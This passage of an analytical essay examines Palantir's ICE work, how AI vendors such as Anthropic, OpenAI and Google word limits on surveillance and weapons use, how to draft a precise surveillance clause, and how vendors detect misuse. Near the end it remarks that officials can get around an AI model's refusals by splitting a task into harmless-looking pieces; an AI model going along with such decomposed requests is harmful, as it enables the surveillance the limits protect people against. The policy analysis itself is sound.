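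Even if the allegation is true, Palantir's denial may be literally accurate, because the agent would have needed only an ordinary case file, not a special database of protesters. The limit Palantir set in 2020 would not have prevented this use, since Palantir kept supplying ICM to HSI while refusing to supply ERO.

Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*, says the observers' files are in ELITE instead. Knutson also reports that an internal HSI document from July described voter data from six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". Much of that data may be public. But Palantir had told Wired that it hosts ELITE without controlling or retaining any of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a customer waiting for Palantir to enter some.

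### Palantir's reasons for staying

Bowman's main argument is that a company can best protect human rights by working with the institutions that put those rights at risk. Security and privacy are both human rights, and an agency that protects one will sometimes intrude on the other. Palantir says it would rather "move towards the hardest problems" than leave them to others.

This argument has some force. Palantir says it built European data protection principles into its products before the law required them, and added the laws of war to its defence software without waiting for a government to ask. It offers these as proof that it treats the law as a minimum standard for its decisions. If ICE is going to deport people anyway, software that warns officers about a court order is probably better than software that doesn't.

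Palantir's examples of good influence all come from other work, though. EFF asked what reports of misuse by ICE the company had received and what it had changed as a result, and Bowman gave no examples. Palantir says its contracts limit what it can disclose, and the UN Principles allow for commercial confidentiality. Confidentiality could explain why Palantir is silent about a particular operation, but it is a poor explanation for why the company has not said how often it reviews the ICE contract or who conducts the review.

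Palantir also relies on its "indelible" audit logs, which record everything users do. These logs can be used to investigate an officer who looks up an ex-wife, but if commanders order a sweep, they will only show that hundreds of officers followed orders. Some people with access may also not have been properly vetted. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials said that every deportation officer's phone comes with ELITE, and that officers without completed background checks were working in all the officials' regions.

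Bowman's firmest denial concerns a "master list" for surveilling citizens. Palantir says that nobody has asked it to build one, that it has never proposed one, and that such a project would be "an existential threat to our business". EFF calls this a red herring, since it never accused Palantir of building a single database. EFF worries that an officer can search many databases through one screen, which for the officer is much like searching a single database.

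The letter ends with a commitment to the institutions of "imperfect but still functioning democracies", whatever their political orientation. This is the familiar case for deferring to elected governments, but Palantir did not defer in 2020, when it turned down ERO's work "under the current Administration". Palantir could answer that it objected to what that administration was doing, not to its politics. That would be a good answer, but it would mean that Palantir should also consider what ICE does now when deciding whether to work for it.

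### The critics' reasons for leaving

EFF bases its argument on Palantir's own commitments to look for foreseeable harm, respond to credible evidence of abuse, and use every means at its disposal, including ending a contract. ICE has meanwhile carried out dragnet raids, and by EFF's account, nearly one in five of its arrests were street arrests of Latino people with neither a criminal record nor a removal order. Since Palantir can't point to anything it has changed in response, EFF concludes that the company should end the contract if it reads its commitments in good faith.

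That conclusion is less certain because, under the UN Principles, a company should try using its leverage before it leaves, and nobody outside Palantir knows whether it has tried. Under its own policy, Palantir is also supposed to support "properly functioning" and "legitimate" institutions whose work conflicts with some rights, which it could cite as a reason to stay. But to rely on this part of the policy, Palantir would have to argue that ICE is functioning properly, and Bowman's letter doesn't include that argument.

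EFF also leaves out what ICE would lose. By Palantir's figures, HSI arrested 3,191 child predators in 2018, and only 1,525 of its 44,069 arrests that year, or 3.5 percent, were of undocumented workers in workplace cases. If Palantir abruptly withdrew ICM, child abuse investigators, like ICM's other users, would lose their case files. Palantir could instead keep supplying HSI's criminal investigations and drop ELITE, which would roughly restore its 2020 position. EFF's demand to end the ICE contract doesn't allow for this, and Palantir doesn't offer it.

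Amnesty wrote to Palantir in 2025, also citing the company's policy (Amnesty International, *Palantir's Links to the Monitoring of Activists and Immigration Enforcement*, 2025). It then called on Palantir to "immediately cease" its immigration enforcement work for the administration (Stanley, *Surveillance Businesses Have Human Rights Responsibilities*, 2025).

Thirteen former employees had published their own letter that May. According to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025), they accused Palantir of violating the principles they had joined it to uphold and of being "increasingly complicit, normalizing authoritarianism". One had worked with the privacy and civil liberties team. Thirteen is a small number for a company that employed about 4,000 people, but the silence of other former employees is weak evidence that they approve, because most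 are asked to sign non-disparagement agreements when they leave and many own Palantir stock.

The letter covers more than ICE, including Elon Musk's cuts to the federal government and the violent language of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, so it is more useful as a protest than as evidence about the software. The signers hoped to start a "domino effect" among technology workers, and something similar may have happened at the French firm Capgemini. After criticism from French lawmakers and others, Capgemini said in early 2026 that it would sell a small American unit with an ICE contract, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The sale may not affect ICE if the buyer keeps the contract.

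### The promise Paul Graham asked for

News of the ImmigrationOS contract also led to an argument on X in April 2025. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote that good programmers could find plenty of work without joining "the company building the infrastructure of the police state". Ted Mabrey, who runs Palantir's commercial business, replied that he looked forward to hiring people who applied because of the post. Graham offered to delete it if Mabrey would publicly promise that Palantir would build nothing to "help the government violate the US constitution". Mabrey dismissed this as "bad faith" and said Palantir had "made this promise so many ways from Sunday", according to SiliconANGLE's *Paul Graham criticizes Palantir over ‘ImmigrationOS’ contract with ICE* (2025).

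If Palantir had already made the promise, it would have had little to lose by repeating it. Mabrey may have felt that doing so on Graham's terms would concede the accusation. MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025) quotes him as adding that employees "believe they are making the world a better place every single day", and many of them no doubt believe this.

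The promise would have settled less than Graham seemed to think. Any police force sometimes violates the constitution, and its case management software supports all its work, including the violations. Taken literally, the promise would bar Palantir from selling almost anything to the police. To be workable, it would have to cover only what Palantir builds for an unconstitutional purpose or knows the customer will use for one.

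The promise also depends on who decides what the constitution forbids. Suppose the courts rule in 2030 that officers may not choose streets for a sweep by counting dots on ELITE's map. If only court rulings count, Palantir could supply the map until then without breaking the promise. If Palantir's own reading counts, the company would have to reject the government lawyers' interpretation, which a believer in democratic deference will not want it to do.

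Much of what the critics object to may be lawful. The Constitution does not generally stop ICE from deporting a gardener who has a final removal order and no criminal record. In 2020 Palantir refused to work with ERO partly because enforcement might be disproportionate, which is a stricter standard than the one Graham later asked it to promise to follow.

The promise would still have been of some use. It would have ruled out building a tool for a purpose the courts had already forbidden, and employees could have quoted it to their managers.

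### Facts, contribution and trust

An independent audit of ELITE's logs would resolve some of the argument. The auditor could count how many searches began with a named person, how many began with a neighbourhood, and how often officers turned off the filters. Palantir's staff have also wanted such facts. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis in January 2026, one employee wrote on Slack, "We need an understanding of our involvement here", according to *Palantir staff reportedly question company’s commitment to civil liberties* (Nusca, 2026).

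The logs would not settle whether the software does more good than harm, because it could make officers more accurate and let them arrest more people. In an example with invented numbers, 10 percent of arrests are wrongful without the software and 6 percent are wrongful with it.

| | Arrests a month | Wrongful share | Wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the app | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| With the app, same number of arrests | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
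| With the app, three times as many arrests | 3,000 | 6% | 180 |

Palantir's claim that better data protects people is correct in the second row and misleading in the third. The app does more harm than good once ICE makes more than about 1,670 arrests a month with it. The ImmigrationOS award describes the aim as "streamlining" arrests, so ICE is presumably paying for more of them.

The two sides would also disagree about how much Palantir's contribution counts. Feng and Stanley list four things that make a vendor more culpable: promoting its services to the government instead of just answering requests, building custom tools, building products few rivals could build, and tailoring the product to an abusive policy. These factors overlap with the contribution half of the blame formula discussed earlier. Feng and Stanley admit they don't know the full answers.

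Akash Jain, a Palantir executive, told staff that the company had "prototyped a new set of data integrations and workflows with ICE", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump’s Ravenous Appetite for Deportations*. This suggests Palantir did more than wait for orders, though it doesn't show who had the idea. The early work concentrated on people who already had final removal orders, according to an internal page quoted in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. Palantir may therefore have begun with a narrower tool than the one officers later described. ICM is plainly a custom product, since Palantir configured it for the agency's needs, according to ICE's contract.

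ICE called Palantir "the sole provider capable" of meeting its requirements. If so, Palantir can't excuse itself by saying that a rival would have built the same thing. But ICE wrote this to justify awarding the contract without competition, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that an agency may depend on a supplier because of the agency's own earlier purchases. Even so, Palantir had spent more than a decade learning about ICE, and a rival would have had only months to catch up, so a refusal in 2025 would probably have caused a real delay.

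Karp has also made it harder to describe Palantir as a neutral supplier. According to Latin Times, he said that immigration was one of the two issues he cares about, and that "this president has performed" on both. He seems to share the campaign's general aim, which most vendors in his position would deny. His remarks do not show that he shares its every purpose, since someone can support strict enforcement and oppose unlawful raids.

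The remaining disagreement is about who will correct ICE. Palantir relies on data-sharing agreements, government oversight and its logs, but its critics see little oversight. According to Loftus, the government never published a privacy assessment for ELITE, although the law requires one. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said the app had not gone through the usual checks against abuse. Members of Congress wrote to DHS about its Palantir contracts (Office of Rep. Dan Goldman, 2026), but their letter can't compel the department to change anything.

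Courts have done better. The Oregon testimony came from a court case, the observers' allegations are now before a judge in Maine, and a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced the documents about voter data. But someone arrested in a sweep has no obvious way to learn that their street appeared on ELITE's map, so they may never challenge it. Many of the people affected also cannot vote.

### What would change their minds

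Palantir has come closest to naming a limit with the master list, which nobody accuses it of building. In his letter, Bowman names no finding about ICE's conduct that would end the contract, but the company's own statements imply several. If the logs showed that officers routinely used ELITE to choose neighbourhoods, that would be a use Palantir says the tool is not for. If DHS kept files on observers as a practice, Palantir would be hosting something much like the protester database it denied knowing about. And if ICE regularly defied court orders, Palantir could hardly keep calling the system around it "functioning". Palantir has not said it would leave in any of these cases.

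EFF hasn't said what finding would change its mind either. It says that human rights are "an outcome, not just a process", which suggests that better outcomes might satisfy it. Suppose an audit found that nearly all ELITE searches concerned people with final removal orders, and that warnings in the app had stopped hundreds of wrongful arrests. EFF would then lose much of its evidence about this tool, and it would have to say whether it objects to Palantir's software or to helping ICE deport anyone. It might reasonably answer that an agency with ICE's record should not have the software even if most searches are proper. Feng and Stanley's four questions are closer to a test, but the answers would only show how culpable Palantir is, not how culpable a company has to be before it should leave.

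Levine asked the independent members of Palantir's board to commission an outside assessment and publish its main findings, which might give both sides some of the facts they lack. The board can ignore him because the founders and executives hold a disproportionate share of the votes. The assessor would presumably also need ICE's permission to see how officers had used ELITE, and ICE is defending itself in court over what officers put into Palantir's systems.

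## Putting "clearly bad" into words

Neither Palantir nor EFF has named a finding that would change its mind, perhaps partly because such a finding is hard to write down. Most people at a software company can think of a government use that is clearly bad, but it is much harder to describe that use so that a stranger at the Pentagon with a job to do will stop at the same point. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the whole dispute might rest on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". In an email that appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Emil Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange over legal language.

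### Clear cases and borderline cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difficulty in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the *core* of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its *penumbra*, and thought that every general word has both.

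In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the penumbra. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, a dictionary definition of "vehicle" can't settle whether to allow it. Somebody has to decide for the first time how much quiet to give up for the child's fun.

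"Mass domestic surveillance" has a core too, such as secret police keeping a file on every household, but purchased data is in the penumbra. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data from other companies. Someone who objects to "surveillance" may never have considered whether buying such data counts.

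The phrase "mass surveillance" has two faults. "Surveillance" is ambiguous, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) defines electronic surveillance much more narrowly than ordinary speakers would. A vendor can fix this by defining the term. "Mass" is vague, because watching one person isn't mass surveillance and watching ten million is, but there is no clear point where one becomes the other. The vendor can fix this only by choosing a number, which will look arbitrary but which it can defend much as a country defends its voting age.

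Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. Suppose veterans mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but not the kind of thing the rule was meant to keep out. Similarly, a relief agency that counts phones in a flood zone handles many people's location records but threatens none of them.

### Who pays for precision

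A vendor could write a vague limit and settle the details as they come up. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic analysis of when that is sensible. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. For Kaplow, the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials set a rule's details before anyone drives, whereas under a standard each driver has to guess and a judge decides afterwards.

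A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, so a rule is the better choice when the same situation keeps coming up. Suppose a precise surveillance clause takes 300 hours to negotiate and a vague one takes 20. Lawyers then need half an hour to resolve each doubtful request under the precise clause and five hours under the vague one. The precise clause takes less time overall once there have been 63 doubtful requests. A military department with a million users might get that many in a day, while a small town's planning office might never get that many.

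The vendor and the agency must do the work of making a clause precise before signing, when both want to finish. Altman called OpenAI's Pentagon deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The harm from a vague clause comes later, and much of it falls on the people under surveillance, who had no part in the negotiation. Both parties can therefore be content with a clause that is far too vague.

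Kaplow also points out that a standard becomes more like a rule as courts decide cases that others can follow. This hardly happens on a classified network, because nobody outside learns of the decisions. The law behind the NSA's phone programme allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court accepted that everybody's call records were relevant because some of them might prove useful to an investigation. This gave the word a definite meaning, but the public did not learn of it for years.

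Rules have their own drawbacks. Officials can go as far as the wording allows, and a ban on analysing phone locations may not cover the same data from a car. A vendor will usually want a rule for the requests it expects and a standard for the ones it can't foresee.

### Orders with a black flag

Armies have also had to define "clearly bad", because a soldier must normally obey orders but must refuse some of them. On 29 October 1956 Israeli border police imposed a curfew on several Arab villages at about half an hour's notice. Farm workers in the fields could not have heard about it. At Kafr Qasim the police followed an order to shoot anyone out after the curfew and killed nearly 50 people as they came home, many of them women and children. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order and mostly let people through.

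An Israeli military court convicted eight of the men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying above it as a warning. The illegality has to be obvious to anyone whose eyes and conscience work. A breach of a formal requirement is not enough, nor is a problem that only a legal expert would notice. All eight men were free by 1960, but the judgment has influenced legal writing.

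Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, uses the same idea. A person who commits a crime under orders has a defence only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The treaty does not extend this to all war crimes, presumably because some depend on facts a soldier can't see. Anyone can tell that shooting prisoners is wrong, but honest officers may disagree about whether shelling a bridge will kill too many civilians for the military gain.

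Illegality is manifest when an ordinary person can see it in the act itself, without expert knowledge or further facts. Surveillance is seldom illegal in such an obvious way. An engineer who sees a request for all phones near a square at noon can't tell whether the agency is looking for a lost child or for dissidents. The surveillance may also be lawful, in which case there is no illegality to see.

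The "manifestly unlawful" test is lenient because soldiers may have seconds to decide and can go to prison for disobeying. A vendor has months to decide, lawyers to consult and ordinarily no duty to obey, so its limits should rule out much more than manifestly unlawful uses. But the test would suit some of its staff. The Intercept found that OpenAI's February 2026 contract allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands. A vendor could promise such engineers that they may stop work immediately, without asking anybody, if an order is manifestly unlawful.

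### Anthropic's policy, exception and red lines

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to "target or track a person" without consent by monitoring the person's location, communications or associations. The ban covers "analysis of previously collected data", so an agency can't avoid it by buying records. It applies to individual and foreign surveillance as well as mass and domestic surveillance. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

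Some of the policy's wording is stricter than Anthropic can intend. Users may not ask Claude to suggest "decisions to investigate", which would stop a police station from asking which of 40 burglary reports to look into first. They also may not use it in any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs" someone's liberty, and every lawful arrest impairs liberty. Other wording is looser. The policy bans scoring people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent", and a government could argue that a notice on its website is notification.

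Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* simplified its rules on law enforcement because earlier exceptions had made it hard to tell what was allowed. But Anthropic kept its largest exception, which lets it tailor restrictions by contract to the "public mission and legal authorities" of "certain governmental customers" if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The June 2024 edition of its *Usage Policy* already contained this exception. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early examples, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing sabotage campaigns.

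For a government customer, then, the strict policy is the starting point for negotiation. Anthropic's two red lines, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, are far narrower. The first still allows an agency to track individuals, and it doesn't cover foreigners abroad. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Tells Pete Hegseth to Take a Hike* notes that Amodei italicized "domestic" in his public statement. The second doesn't cover a weapon whose operator has two seconds to approve each target. A company that means to keep a promise whatever the consequences has good reason to promise little, so the narrow wording isn't necessarily hypocritical.

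The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" instead, a phrase that "leaves plenty of room" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a government could lawfully have an AI read every message in a large database today and score each citizen for "presumed loyalty". Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), warned in a court brief about what AI tools could do with the data agencies already collect. OpenAI's general policy bans "unauthorized monitoring", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, but such a ban may not help much when the customer can authorise its own monitoring.

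### OpenAI's terms before and after amendment

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the company's contract for classified work with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The extracts allow "all lawful purposes" and then add limits. OpenAI published them on 28 February and announced stronger terms on surveillance on 2 March. The table lists the most important wording and how a determined government lawyer could use it.

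| Wording | Version | What it could admit |
|---|---|---|
| "unconstrained monitoring" | February | Monitoring under any constraint, however loose |
| "private information" | February | Records that anyone can buy, if they no longer count as private |
| "as consistent with these authorities" | February | Whatever the listed laws already allow |
| "intentionally used" | March | Americans' data that turns up in a search for somebody else |
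| "deliberate tracking" | March | A single search, if tracking means following someone over time |
| "the Department understands" | March | A later change in what the department understands |

OpenAI staff defended the February terms, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Boaz Barak, who works on safety, said the terms did not permit analysis of bulk data about Americans bought from brokers, and Katrina Mulligan, who runs national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such analysis. But the published February wording does not mention purchased data. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, soon conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

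The March terms forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. They omit the word "mass", so they are broader than OpenAI's public red line. EFF objects to the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", because the US government has long interpreted those laws as allowing a great deal of surveillance. If the phrase limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, the ban adds nothing to existing law.

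Reading the clause to ban only unlawful purchases is possible but strained. Agencies can usually buy data lawfully, so such a ban would forbid almost nothing, and lawyers generally avoid readings that leave words with no effect. Reading it to ban all deliberate tracking of Americans is also a problem, because the military then could not use the model to follow one American spy even with a judge's approval, and the Pentagon presumably did not mean to agree to that.

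The word "intentionally" is the more serious weakness. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, thought the new text was better but that the government could "drive a truck through" that word. There is a precedent in Section 702 of FISA, which let the NSA target foreigners but not Americans. According to a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *nsa* page, the NSA kept the messages of Americans who were in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI could search them later. An agent could therefore read an American's email without anyone having intentionally targeted an American. The post reported that the authority had just lapsed.

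The contract's weapons terms are weaker than OpenAI's public promise. OpenAI's red line is that its technology won't be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract forbids only "independently" directing them, and only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves each shot. The department can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI says the contract holds the government to today's laws and policies, but in the published extracts only this directive carries a date, and the date appears in a sentence about testing.

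The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. That is a fair description of the weapons terms, apart from whatever protection OpenAI's technical controls provide. It is too harsh on the surveillance terms after March, which give OpenAI at least some grounds for objecting. But a definition or exception elsewhere in a contract can make a good clause ineffective, so Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* reasonably asks OpenAI for more information.

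### Google and the word "appropriate"

Google's 2018 principles listed things it would not build, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or directly facilitate injury, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Both descriptions left many cases unclear. Project Maven's principal purpose could be described as labeling video or as helping to aim bombs. And since nearly every state spies, it is hard to identify a norm that forbids much of it.

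In February 2025 Google dropped the list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In Kaplow's terms, Google replaced a few rough rules with a standard that it applies itself. The old list left some cases unclear, but it plainly forbade software to guide a missile. Under the new principles Google can build that software if it finds the oversight appropriate.

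The word "appropriate" is common in this field. The Pentagon's own directive relies on it, and The Decoder reports that earlier Pentagon drafts for Anthropic softened commitments with "as appropriate". The word is useful when two parties trust each other and can't predict the details, but without that trust it postpones the argument until after the contract has started.

In addition to its principles, Google had rules for people using its models. As recently as 2024, Klyman found that these rules prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". Read literally, that would rule out nearly all intelligence work, but a government can negotiate different terms.

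### A standard for the model to apply

Anthropic has also tried to write a standard for Claude itself. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values it wants Claude to have. Claude is supposed to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process or by fraud, coercion or getting around constitutional limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether those who hold it act openly or rely on secrecy.

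A general who wants help planning a coup fails on every count. An elected government that secretly asks for a list of protesters is a harder case, because it won a fair election and its courts still work, but it is hiding what it does. Anthropic doesn't say how to weigh these considerations, and Claude may see only one request out of thousands. Still, a model that can apply a standard to every request in seconds removes much of the expense that worried Kaplow. But an official can't be sure in advance what the model will refuse, which is a serious objection in a war.

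*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, by the law professor Abiri (2026), makes the more basic criticism that Anthropic's constitution does not govern the models where ethical limits matter most. Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", and the document itself excludes some specialised models. Anthropic's statement is a little weaker than Abiri's conclusion, since a military model might share much of the same training. But a customer or a citizen can't rely on that possibility, and Abiri is right that the contract rather than the constitution actually limited the Pentagon.

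### Drafting a clause

Suppose a vendor sells a general-purpose model to a US agency and wants to forbid mass domestic surveillance. Before writing anything, it should decide what it wants to happen in some concrete cases. Here are six:

- Bought location data: the agency buys a month of location records for 200,000 phones and asks who regularly visits a city's mosques.
- One suspect's contacts: a judge has approved a search of a suspected bomber's phone records, and the agency wants a list of the 140 people he called.
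- Everyone at a protest: somebody broke a dozen windows during a march, and the agency wants the names of all 8,000 people whose phones were nearby.
- Foreigners abroad: analysts search the calls of two million people in a hostile country for signs of an attack. Some 3,000 people in the United States are on the other end of those calls.
- A flood: the agency uses phone locations to estimate how many people are still in a flooded district, without identifying anyone.
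- Separate look-ups: officers look up one person at a time, without going to a judge, but between them they profile 4,000 Americans a month.

The vendor wants to block the mosque search, the protest list and the 4,000 profiles, and to allow the rest. Reasonable people could disagree, particularly about the foreigners, but the vendor has to start somewhere. Its first draft is the obvious one:

> The agency will not use the model for mass domestic surveillance.

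This settles very little. The agency's lawyers reply that buying a list isn't surveillance, that 8,000 people isn't "mass", and that the agency is investigating broken windows, not protesters. Federal judges in Mississippi have rejected warrants for "tower dumps", the records of every phone that connected to a cell tower, according to Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* page. An agency that can't get the protest records that way may try to buy something similar. The separate look-ups pass because each one concerns a single person. A cautious official, though, may cancel the flood estimate even though nobody objects to it.

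The vendor's first revision replaces the vague words with an act and a number:

> The agency will not use the model to analyse the location, communications, online activity or associations of more than 100 people in the United States in any 30-day period, wherever it got the records.

The revision now clearly forbids the mosque search, the protest list and the separate look-ups, which were what worried the vendor. But it also forbids all the other uses, because the suspect has 140 contacts, the flood estimate uses the phones of a whole district, and the foreign calls involve 3,000 people in the United States. Since letters are communications, an agency that signed this clause couldn't even use the model to sort its incoming mail, and it would soon ignore the clause.

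The second revision narrows the act and adds exceptions:

> The agency will not use the model to identify, profile or track protected people from records of their location, communications, online activity or associations, if it knows or should know that its searches together will cover more than 100 of them in any 30 days. Protected people are everyone in the United States, and American citizens and permanent residents anywhere. This applies whether the agency collected the records, bought them or found them in public. The 100 does not include (a) anyone a judge has named in an order, and that person's direct contacts; (b) people who have freely agreed; or (c) people whose messages appear in intelligence about foreigners abroad, unless the agency searches for them.

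| Case | Vendor's aim | First draft | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought location data | Block | Unclear | Blocked | Blocked |
| One suspect's contacts | Allow | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Everyone at a protest | Block | Unclear | Blocked | Blocked |
| Foreigners abroad | Allow | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| A flood | Allow | Unclear | Blocked | Allowed |
| Separate look-ups | Block | Probably allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

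The wording now gives the result the vendor wanted in all six cases. "Identify, profile or track" permits the flood estimate and the mail. "Should know" prevents the agency from arguing that it was interested only in a dozen window-breakers, because it could hardly fail to realise it was searching 8,000 people. The end of exception (c) closes the gap that let the FBI search for Americans in messages collected under Section 702.

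The word "direct" in exception (a) sharply limits how many people it covers. NSA analysts using the phone records could once go three steps out from a suspect, to the contacts of the contacts of the suspect's contacts. If everyone has 140 contacts and none overlap, one step reaches 140 people and three steps reach about 2.7 million.

But a clause that works for the cases its author thought of will fail on others. Suppose a judge names one protest organiser, who belongs to a group chat with 8,000 members. The other members may all count as the organiser's direct contacts, so an exception written for bombers would again allow the protest list. The vendor could limit the exception to people who exchanged one-to-one messages with the named person.

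After a bombing in a stadium, the agency wants to identify the 5,000 people whose phones were near the explosion. It can't name a suspect to a judge because the search is meant to find one. The clause treats this exactly like the protest with the broken windows, though the bombing is worse. An emergency exception would help, but officials tend to stretch the word "emergency." The vendor could limit the exception to cases where somebody has died or is in immediate danger, and require a judge to review the search within 48 hours.

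The clause also lets the agency profile 90 journalists a month. That is far from mass surveillance, but it may damage a democracy more than the protest list does. Lowering the limit to 50 would still let the agency profile 50 journalists, so the vendor needs a separate clause that forbids targeting people for what they say, print or believe, whatever the number. The word "domestic" also leaves the two million foreigners without any protection. A vendor that is uncomfortable with this should write another limit for them, because broadening this one would bring back the first revision.

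### The parts of a usable clause

The last draft defines an act, a scale, a protected group, a state of mind and exceptions, but it still doesn't specify who interprets it. Most limits on a government's use need all six elements, though the details vary considerably by subject.

The clause should describe an act that an engineer could recognise in a log. For a weapon, "select and fire at a target that no person has approved" is better than "fully autonomous". Scale matters for surveillance but may not matter for weapons, where a vendor may reasonably object to even one death. Where scale matters, the clause has to set the period over which searches are counted and count them across the whole agency.

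A vendor can easily misdefine the protected group by copying a legal term. OpenAI's terms use "U.S. persons", which in American surveillance law usually covers citizens and permanent residents but not a student from India living in Ohio on a visa. The Fourth Amendment may well protect that student. A vendor that wants to protect everyone in the country should write "everyone in the country" instead of "U.S. persons".

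Lawyers rank states of mind roughly from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence, and the higher ones are harder to prove. Criminal law often requires a high one because the accused may go to prison. An agency that breaks a use restriction loses only some software, so the vendor can fairly use a lower standard such as "should know", which is a negligence standard. An official who makes an honest mistake can correct it and carry on.

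Exceptions are safest when they expire after a fixed time and somebody outside the agency has to confirm that they apply. Judges are the natural choice, but the clause has to require an order about a particular person, because the phone programme had a judge's approval to cover nearly everybody.

Careful wording is wasted if the customer alone decides what it means. A vendor and an agency can read the same contract differently, and the agency will act long before a court could settle the disagreement. The government will seldom let a vendor decide, for the reasons Michael gave, and a vendor that lets the government decide has more or less agreed to any lawful use. The vendor and the agency could instead let someone they both accept decide, such as a retired judge with a security clearance.

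The vendor and the agency would also have to agree on whether the disputed searches continue while the judge decides. If they continue for six months and the judge then rules against the agency, it will already have identified the protesters. If they stop, the vendor can hold up an investigation just by raising an objection. A sensible compromise is to stop searches that would identify people in bulk and allow those that concern one named suspect.

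## Finding misuse and ending service

Someone has to notice that an agency may have broken a clause before a retired judge or anyone else can decide whether it did. The agency has little reason to tell the vendor, so the vendor has to rely on its own records and on what others report.

### What a vendor can see

A cloud vendor always has billing and access records, which show how much storage a customer rents and where, which services it runs and which accounts log in. If the interior ministry's analysis office rented space for several million hours of audio and ordered automatic transcription, the vendor could suspect, without listening to any of the audio, that the office was storing intercepted calls. But a court service that archives its hearings might have a similar bill, so the records only give the vendor a reason to ask what the recordings are.

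An audit right lets the vendor, or an auditor it trusts, read the logs of what users did. Governments often resist audits, as Italy did with Paragon. A vendor can write into the contract that refusing an audit is a breach, so that it can end service after a refusal without proving misuse.

An AI model can also refuse a request, which blocks it immediately and, on the vendor's own cloud, can leave a record. One refused request for protesters' names may be somebody testing the system, but two hundred from the same office would be hard to explain that way. Officials can get around refusals by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, so a lack of refusals is only weak evidence that there is no misuse.

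The vendor's engineers may learn more about misuse than logs record, especially if they work beside the customer. But outsiders have exposed most of the known cases. The vendor depends on outsiders even more when its product is on a classified network or any system the customer runs itself.

| Source of evidence | On the vendor's own cloud | On a classified or customer-run system |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and access records | Storage, services, accounts and times | Often little more than the number of licences |
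| Audit rights | Logs, if the contract lets the vendor read them | Logs, if the customer admits an auditor with a clearance |
| Model refusals | Block the request and can alert the vendor | Can still block the request, but the vendor may never hear of it |
| Vendor's staff | Can report what they see | Only cleared staff see anything, and secrecy rules may stop them from reporting it |
| Journalists, researchers and victims | Can expose misuse, usually late | Can expose misuse, usually later still |

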